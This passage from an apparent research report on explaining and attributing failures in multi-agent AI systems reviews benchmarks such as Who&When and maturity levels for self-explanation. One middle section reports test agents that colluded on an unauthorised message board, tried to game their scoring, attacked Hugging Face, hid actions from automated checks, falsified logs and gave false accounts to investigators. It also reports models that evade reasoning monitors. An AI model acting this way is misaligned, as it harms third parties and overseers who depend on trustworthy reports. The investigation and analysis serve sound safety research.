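so correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

After the correction, the steps before t stay the same, but the later ones change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even a harmless one, because a run in which every later step is right will succeed anyway. More sensibly, the experts who labelled the logs looked for the most serious mistakes, the ones that led directly to the failure. But they judged this by reading the logs, not by rerunning the teams with the mistake corrected. Each expert was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

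The resulting dataset, Who&When, covers 127 teams. Zhang and colleagues used it to test three ways of searching a log with a language model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a decisive mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven such decisions.

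The table gives average accuracy with GPT-4o across automatically generated teams and Magentic-One, each with and without access to the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5 per cent for finding the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the step, are correct but come from different methods. The method that is best at finding the agent does worse than chance at finding the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires the whole conversation, whereas language models struggle to locate one detail in a long text. Finding the agent is also an easier test. An agent may act many times in one run, so software can name the right agent but point to the wrong message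 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Combining two methods helped a little. The model first named an agent from the whole log, then searched only that agent's steps. This found the decisive step in 12.3 per cent of Magentic-One's failures, compared with 7.9 per cent for the step-by-step method alone. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three basic methods found almost no decisive steps.

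The methods were more useful for analysing many failures together than for explaining a single one. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, even though she couldn't rely on the explanation of any particular failure.

### Replaying a run to find the cause

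Results had improved by October 2026, but not enough to trust a single answer. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method on Who&When with three models. The method identified the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the right step in 22 to 27 per cent. Part of the apparent gain comes from a difference in averaging. *DeFA* gives every log equal weight, which would have made the 2025 figure for the step about 16 per cent instead of 14. In about 60 per cent of cases, the chosen step was within three steps of the right one. That would narrow a developer's search to seven messages, which she could read in a few minutes.

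These figures come from asking a model to read a log. Several newer methods try to establish what would have happened otherwise. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes two of them. A2P guides a language model through the counterfactual reasoning in stages. AgenTracer is a small model that learned from runs whose causes its developers had tested, in two ways:

- *Counterfactual replay* starts from a failed run. The software replaces one action with a better one, lets the team continue from there and records whether it now succeeds.
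- *Fault injection* starts from a successful run. The software inserts an error and records whether the team now fails.

According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the developers trained AgenTracer on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. AgenTracer takes a new log and outputs the decisive step and its reasoning.

Fault injection also produces better test data. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its creators inserted a controlled error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them experimental evidence of what caused each failure, while the experts who labelled the original dataset had to rely on their judgement.

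A language model can respond differently each time, so one successful replay doesn't prove that the correction made the difference. A developer would have to replay the run several times with and without the correction. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than the ones agents make on their own. A run with one inserted error doesn't test how well software handles failures that several agents caused together.

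### When several agents share the blame

A vote illustrates the problem with blaming a failure on one agent and one step. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and three choose the wrong one. Correcting any one of the three would reverse the result, so all three votes are decisive errors, and taking the earliest would mean blaming whichever of the three voted first. If four agents choose the wrong answer, correcting any one of them would not change the result, so by the same definition the failure has no decisive error.

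*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes real failures with this structure in teams that estimated probabilities. In one team, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. As with the ten drones, the explanation lies in how the agents influenced each other, so naming the agent that gave way or the one that wrote the final number is not enough to explain the failure.

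*DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable attribution, even though the data is built around single errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes of a failure can interact.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by accepting several steps as causes of one failure. It also requires software to explain why each step contributed and what the agent should have done instead. This is closer to an explanation in Beyer and colleagues' sense than "the web agent, step 2", which gives no reason. For the ferry fare, a good answer would list the old fares, the missing child discount and the careless check, with a remedy for each. Reasons are harder to grade than step numbers, so the benchmark uses a language model to score them from 1 to 10 against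 human annotations. Three different judges ranked the tested models in much the same order, which makes the ranking more dependable but doesn't show that any given reason is true.

### Agents that organised themselves during a test

During safety testing in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then investigated on OpenAI's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

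OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone. But an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents came to share an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

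Although nobody appointed a leader, one agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another that had the same task and began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as announcing a plan and waiting to see whether anyone vetoed it. These rules sometimes worked well, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

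The agents' accounts of how this organisation arose were unreliable. The agent that founded the main board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware that its own messages had inspired the others. An investigator who relied on this agent would have received a false account with no sign of deceit. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that an emergent organisation needs an outside observer fits this case well, even though these agents could write fluently about what they were doing.

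If the founder, the obvious choice for a single agent to blame, had never run, another agent would probably have started a board that served the same purpose. A smaller board had started about five hours earlier, and OpenAI reported that agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May. The agents also invented personal mailboxes at least twice, apparently independently.

Conditions that many agents shared explain more. The agents had impossible tasks, a way to communicate and a tendency to help each other. They also expected a program to read their transcripts and disqualify any improperly obtained answer, so they put great effort into finding out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Without this false belief, agents could have submitted the improper answers they already had, and the projects that led to the attack would have had little purpose. No agent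 could have given this explanation, because none had found out that the belief was false.

### What the investigators asked

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The table gives the answers in brief.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available one |
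| What were their instructions? | To exploit a given program using only a given flaw; other agents later sent them requests |
| What happened, in order? | The main board began on 8 July, large joint projects on 9 July and the main attack on 11 July |
| How did the agents reason? | Most hoped to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, but rarely from people |
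| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to cover root causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would address them. Those questions matter most to a regulator deciding whether such tests can continue. Hugging Face would also need to know about the safeguards to judge who was responsible.

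### What they read

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working text that a model writes before it acts. Many transcripts were several million tokens long, too much for people to read in the six days available, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some selected parts of the transcripts.

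The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI repeated with a larger sample, suggested that the set contained only about 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, in which the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. The method needs two independent records of the same events, which is a good reason for an explanation facility to store messages separately from the agents' own logs.

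The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, although one was about nine hours off. That is accurate enough to date a switch between projects, but not always to tell which of two agents had an idea first.

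The investigators also couldn't rerun the research model with solvable tasks or without a message board, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. Their account of the causes is therefore based on reading the records, like the labels in the first Who&When dataset.

### How they inferred the agents' motives

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the figure of about 700 participants by searching every transcript for activity that was part of the attack or clearly served it. That is 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, but many of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack. Among 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack developed, more than 90 per cent joined in.

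The investigators analysed the motives of only 100 of the 700 agents, the ones that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had AI analysts tag the motives in each agent's written reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
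| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts classed information about the scoring as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They also thought the two motives were hard to separate, because an agent might seek other agents' records to learn how the scoring worked.

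The choice of agents also matters. Those that joined in the busiest hour found an attack already under way, with many others taking part. The few that started it and those that joined in the afternoon may have had different reasons. The table is decent evidence that interest in the scoring was widespread, but it doesn't show the motives of the whole group.

One way to check a stated motive is to compare it with behaviour. The agent that had assigned so much work hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to its own task. After other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which fits that motive. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. Similarly, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They may have wanted to help, but several had concluded that they were already disqualified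 and had little to lose.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The written reasoning was valuable because much of it was frank. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, though this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Action logs alone could have shown that no agent alerted a person, but not that a few had considered it.

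The agents wrote in a compressed style full of private names, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. The investigators' AI analysts also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

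The records were not fully reliable either. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. It is also unclear why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Because they stopped, the investigators don't know whether the agents would eventually have achieved their goals.

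The conclusion about concealment is especially uncertain. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, which may mean that they rarely tried to or that they did not write such plans down. Cemri and Pan found that a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action accounted for 13.2 per cent of the failures they counted, which is a reason for caution.

This kind of evidence is becoming weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are declining. In its tests, which the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 describes in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), one recent model could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out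 of their reasoning when told to. If a model can plan that much without writing, an investigator can conclude little from a transcript that shows no motive.

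## How far existing systems have got

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no explanation facility, so the investigators had to piece together an explanation from messages and transcripts. Beyer and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to find out how many systems can explain themselves. In April 2025 they searched four digital libraries for papers published since 2000. Two of them independently screened each paper by its title, abstract and keywords, and they then read the remaining papers in full.

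| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 507 |
| Left after the first reading | 154 |
| Left after reading the full text | 105 |
| Contained a definition of explainability, sometimes only an implied one | 56 |
| Met the review's definition of self-explainability | 24 |

Of the 105 papers that passed the full reading, 24 met the definition and 81 did not. Thirteen of the 81 were literature reviews, and many of the others describe methods that only rank input features or highlight parts of an image. The 81 also include work by Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, who developed searchable histories for adaptive systems.

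### Six levels

Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale modelled on the ones engineers use to grade autonomy. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. The last column of the table shows what each level could mean for the ten drones.

| Level | What the system can do | The ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation | The operator sees dots on a map |
| 1 | Has an explanation that someone can access while it runs | The operator asks why the fleet is turning east and gets the reason |
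| 2 | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining, and explains it unprompted | A message appears as the fleet tips towards east |
| 3 | Tailors explanations to different groups | The operator gets a sentence, the developer the key messages |
| 4 | Adapts explanations to specific needs and elaborates on request | The operator asks a follow-up question and gets more detail |
| 5 | Explains past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group | The family learns whether the fleet would have gone north without the two early switches |

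The review treats 13 of the 24 approaches as realised, eight of them at level 1 and five at level 2. One of the five is the smart home with the Spotlight. Another, by Kridalukmana and colleagues, runs in a driving simulator and shows an explanation whenever an event requires one. The other 11 approaches are concepts, rated at the level they would reach if built.

According to the review's text, only MAB-EX reaches level 4 as a concept, and its implementation is far below that. In the review's summary table, however, MAB-EX is at level 3, and a framework by Drechsler and colleagues, listed directly below it, is at level 4. The text is probably right, because Blumreiter and colleagues designed MAB-EX to adapt to each recipient, whereas Drechsler and colleagues left explanations for different audiences to future work.

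The figure of 24 is generous. Nine of the 24 approaches are at level 1, which Beyer and colleagues describe as merely ready for self-explainability. That leaves 15 that are self-explainable on the scale, and only five of those exist. Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that they applied their definition flexibly. For example, they exclude most methods that produce heat maps, because the user has to supply the causal link, but they give level 2 to a program that detects camouflaged objects and outputs a heat map, some percentages and a text.

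### What the search missed

The search matched only papers containing a word such as "self-explaining", "self-interpreting", "self-diagnosing" or "self-reflecting", so it would miss a paper on "explainable swarms" that used no such word. The review's title mentions self-organising systems, but the review cites nothing by Naiseh, Mualla, Agrawal, Boggess or Kraus.

The search probably missed the delivery-drone work more because of its search terms than its choice of libraries. One of the four libraries, ScienceDirect, carries the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which published the larger HAExA study. Different search terms might not have found the robot-team papers by Boggess and colleagues, because they appeared at AI conferences that publish their proceedings outside the four libraries.

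The search also worked unevenly across the libraries. ScienceDirect supplied 359 of the 507 papers, although its search used a short list of whole words that left out "self-explaining" and "self-explanatory". Springer supplied only 11 papers, none of which made the final selection. The wildcards in the Springer search were inside quotation marks, which may have stopped them from working.

As the review describes them, none of the 24 approaches explains how a swarm or robot team reached a joint decision. The review's search terms may have missed such work, but researchers who use the word "self-explaining" seem mostly to have single systems in mind. Of the 24 papers, only the one on MAB-EX lists distributing the work over several agents as a future task.

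The review appeared in June 2026, but its literature search dates from 14 months earlier, and researchers have published more on groups of agents since then. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a method in which a language model queries a traffic simulator over several rounds and turns the results into an explanation. The paper reports tests with five language models on ten driving scenarios, some of which included irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. The maps of herding prey in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* are newer still, but they are a tool for researchers, not an explanation facility.

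### Asking for an explanation or receiving one unprompted

A system that answers only on request can't be rated above level 1, however good its answers are. That limit makes sense for a drone operator, who may not notice that anything needs explaining until it is too late, but less sense for an accident investigator, who always starts with a question. The factory operators in Heider and colleagues' interviews also wanted explanations when they asked for them. The drone studies showed that unprompted explanations compete with the map for the operator's attention.

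Whether people want an explanation depends heavily on how surprised they are. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey in which 33 students and academics read about robots' behaviour in a household. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half the readers wanted one at a given level of surprise, about 77 per cent would want one at the next. A system that volunteers explanations therefore has to predict what will surprise a particular person. A system that waits for requests avoids this problem, but people can't ask about something they haven't noticed. A good explanation facility therefore needs to be able to do both, and scoring the two abilities separately would be more informative.

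The scale also doesn't measure soundness, so a facility could reach level 4 with explanations that were fluent, well timed and personalised but false. It doesn't distinguish between explaining one agent and explaining a collective either. Leue and colleagues cite an earlier scale by Bersani and colleagues, which combines increasing levels of explainability with a metric for how explainable a system is at a given level.

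### The cases on the scale

The placings in the next table are the author's own, not the review's, and follow the wording of the levels strictly. Brackets mark concepts.

| Case | Level | Reason | Single agent or collective outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridStix, explained by its goals | (1) | Support staff would look up the recorded reasons | Collective, but treated as one unit |
| Web application with a separate reward for each goal | 2 | The dashboard picks out decisions and explains them | Single agent |
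| Smart home with a Spotlight | 1 | The occupant has to ask | Collective, one cause at a time |
| MAB-EX | (4) | It would detect the need to explain, adapt to the recipient and learn from follow-up questions | Single control system |
| CEMA | 1 | The passenger has to ask | Single agent |
| HAExA | 2 | Drones report changes of plan unprompted | Single agent |
| DroneResponse | 2 | Explanations appear automatically | Single agent |
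| Robot teams studied by Boggess and colleagues | 1 | The operator has to ask | Collective |
| AXIS, for shared rides | 0 | It offers favourable comparisons, not reasons | Neither |
| Agents that schedule meetings, by Rachmut and colleagues | 1 | The user has to ask | Collective |
| Failure attribution in teams of language-model agents | 0 | It names an agent and a step but gives no reason | Collective failure, blamed on a single agent |

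This report places two systems lower than the review does. The review gives the smart home level 2, but the Spotlight starts its search when the occupant asks a question. The review also notes that Houzé and colleagues left the question of what should trigger an explanation for later work. It gives GridStix level 2 as a concept. Bencomo and colleagues want the system to keep a meaningful history of its adaptations, but someone would still have to consult that history.

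The review's search missed HAExA and DroneResponse, two working systems at level 2. Neither goes higher, so the gaps in the search affect the review's counts more than its conclusion that no working system has passed level 2.

In this table, the working systems that give explanations without being asked all explain single agents, while those that explain a collective outcome do so only when asked. These cases aren't a representative sample, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that a drone can easily detect a change in its own beliefs, whereas only a component that observes the whole fleet can detect that a joint decision needs explaining. For the ten drones, such a component could count the messages for each area and alert the operator when one area's count rises above the others even though no drone has taken a new sensor reading, but a developer would have to learn how the fleet fails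 before writing that rule.

### Does the explanation help people do something?

The levels describe what a facility does but don't measure how well it works. A direct way to test that is to compare how people perform a task with and without its explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to identify why a trained agent had run into a problem. The table gives the share who found the cause.

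| What had changed in the agent's world | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Someone moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Someone obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |

Explanations helped in all three scenarios. In the first, they raised the odds of a correct answer almost twelvefold, yet nearly three quarters of the people who received them still answered incorrectly. A developer therefore needs the percentage of correct answers, as well as the change in odds, to judge whether the explanations are good enough. In the second scenario, a third of the people found the cause without an explanation. In a study with no comparison group, such as the first one by Metzger and colleagues, those answers would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

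Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use measures that a computer can calculate during development. *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Straub, Sihler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed approaches that researchers had tested empirically and found only a few. The tests often didn't match the stated aims, especially when the aim was trust or understanding.

### When satisfaction and understanding diverge

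Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people when fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. They formed three groups of 63:

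- One group also received reasons, for example that people who will live long should claim later because their monthly payments will be higher.
- Another received empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run.
- The third received no explanations.

Everyone then did ten more cases without help. The group that had received reasons was wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the group given empty explanations and 2.9 for the group given none. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, yet their average satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

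This is good evidence that satisfaction scores can fail to reflect a real difference, but the score used here was crude. It averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent, not about its explanations. Participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them were inconclusive. Those ratings were also higher among people who made smaller errors, so they partly reflect how well people did.

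The new robot-team summaries by Boggess and colleagues improved people's answers but did not significantly increase their satisfaction, even though participants learned their scores before rating how satisfied they were. The researchers suspect that participants found the flowchart layout of the older summaries more familiar.

People might also say in a survey that they are satisfied with an empty explanation of a collective decision, such as "the fleet went east to find the hiker". Asking them to predict what the fleet would do next time would probably show that they had learned little from it.

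### Testing whether an explanation is true

Task performance and satisfaction don't show that an explanation is sound. To test that, researchers need to know the real cause of the behaviour, so they often create it themselves. Houzé and colleagues did this with the new television that dimmed the lights, as did the researchers who inserted errors into successful runs of language-model teams.

An explanation can be tested by how well it predicts behaviour, even when the cause of that behaviour is unknown. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a language model's explanation of itself as useful if it helps an outside judge predict the model's behaviour. Suppose the explanation is that the model refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. The judge can use it to predict whether the model will refuse new requests, some with the word and some without, and then compare the predictions with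 what the model does.

The same test could work for a swarm. A developer could run a hundred new simulations to check the explanation that the fleet goes wherever most messages point after the first minute. But a false explanation can also predict well. If drone 6's messages usually go out first, an observer who mistakes it for the leader will often predict correctly. To expose the mistake, the developer would have to change drone 6's opinion in the simulation without changing the timing of its messages, then do the same with another drone that transmits early. If drone 6 has no special influence, both changes should affect the fleet about equally.

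### Robustness

An explanation is robust if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers measure robustness for ordinary explainable AI but had not yet measured it for self-explanations. *From Features to Actions* (2026) similarly tests robustness for conventional models but not for AI agents. For conventional models, it checks whether rankings of input features stay stable when the data changes slightly. For agents, it uses a language model to score records of their behaviour against a list of criteria, then compares the scores with whether the agents succeeded.

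The review's finding holds for the papers it covers, but its search missed at least one relevant set of tests, which Gyevnar and colleagues ran on CEMA. CEMA explains one car's decisions, so those tests don't cover cases where reports from other agents are missing.

Robustness is harder to test for a collective, because one message can change the outcome. If a developer removes a message and the fleet goes north instead, the explanation should change too. To test the explanation alone, the developer should keep the flight the same and remove some of its records. Suppose the facility attributes the choice of east to two early switches when it has all 600 entries, but to something else when 20 unrelated entries are missing. An operator then can't rely on it in the field, where radio reports get lost.

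### Standards and benchmarks

Beyer and colleagues found no official or de facto standard for evaluating explanations. Better evaluation was also the most common suggestion for future work, appearing in 22 of the 105 papers. Without a standard, nobody can compare the systems in the table above, because HAExA's ratings, CEMA's agreement with experts and the test scores for robot teams measure different things on different tasks.

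In August 2026, Leue and colleagues found that there was still no universally applicable definition or guide for building self-explaining systems. They cite Walke and colleagues, who analysed the EU's AI Act and concluded that its rules are too abstract to provide specific metrics for explainability.

Researchers have proposed some relevant benchmarks since the review's search. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes EvalXRL, which would score explanations of trained agents by how well they help a programmer find and repair faults, something developers care about. A language model would stand in for the programmer to keep costs down, and whether this would make the results too unreliable is an open question in the proposal. EvalXRL has hypotheses but no results yet.

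*SwarmBench* (2026) covers groups of language-model agents, with 400 test items in eight tasks. It measures how well a model divides up work, delegates it and combines the results, but not how well anyone can explain the outcome. The Who&When datasets do test explanations of a team's failures, but they cover only language-model agents and mostly check whether software can name the agent and step that caused the failure.

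None of these benchmarks tests explanations of how a swarm reached a decision. Simulated swarms would be a good basis for one that does, because a developer can repeat a run with the same random numbers but one message removed, and see whether that message changed the result. The benchmark could score an explanation facility on whether it identifies the messages that changed the result, whether it still does so when records are incomplete, and whether its explanations help operators make better decisions about when to intervene.
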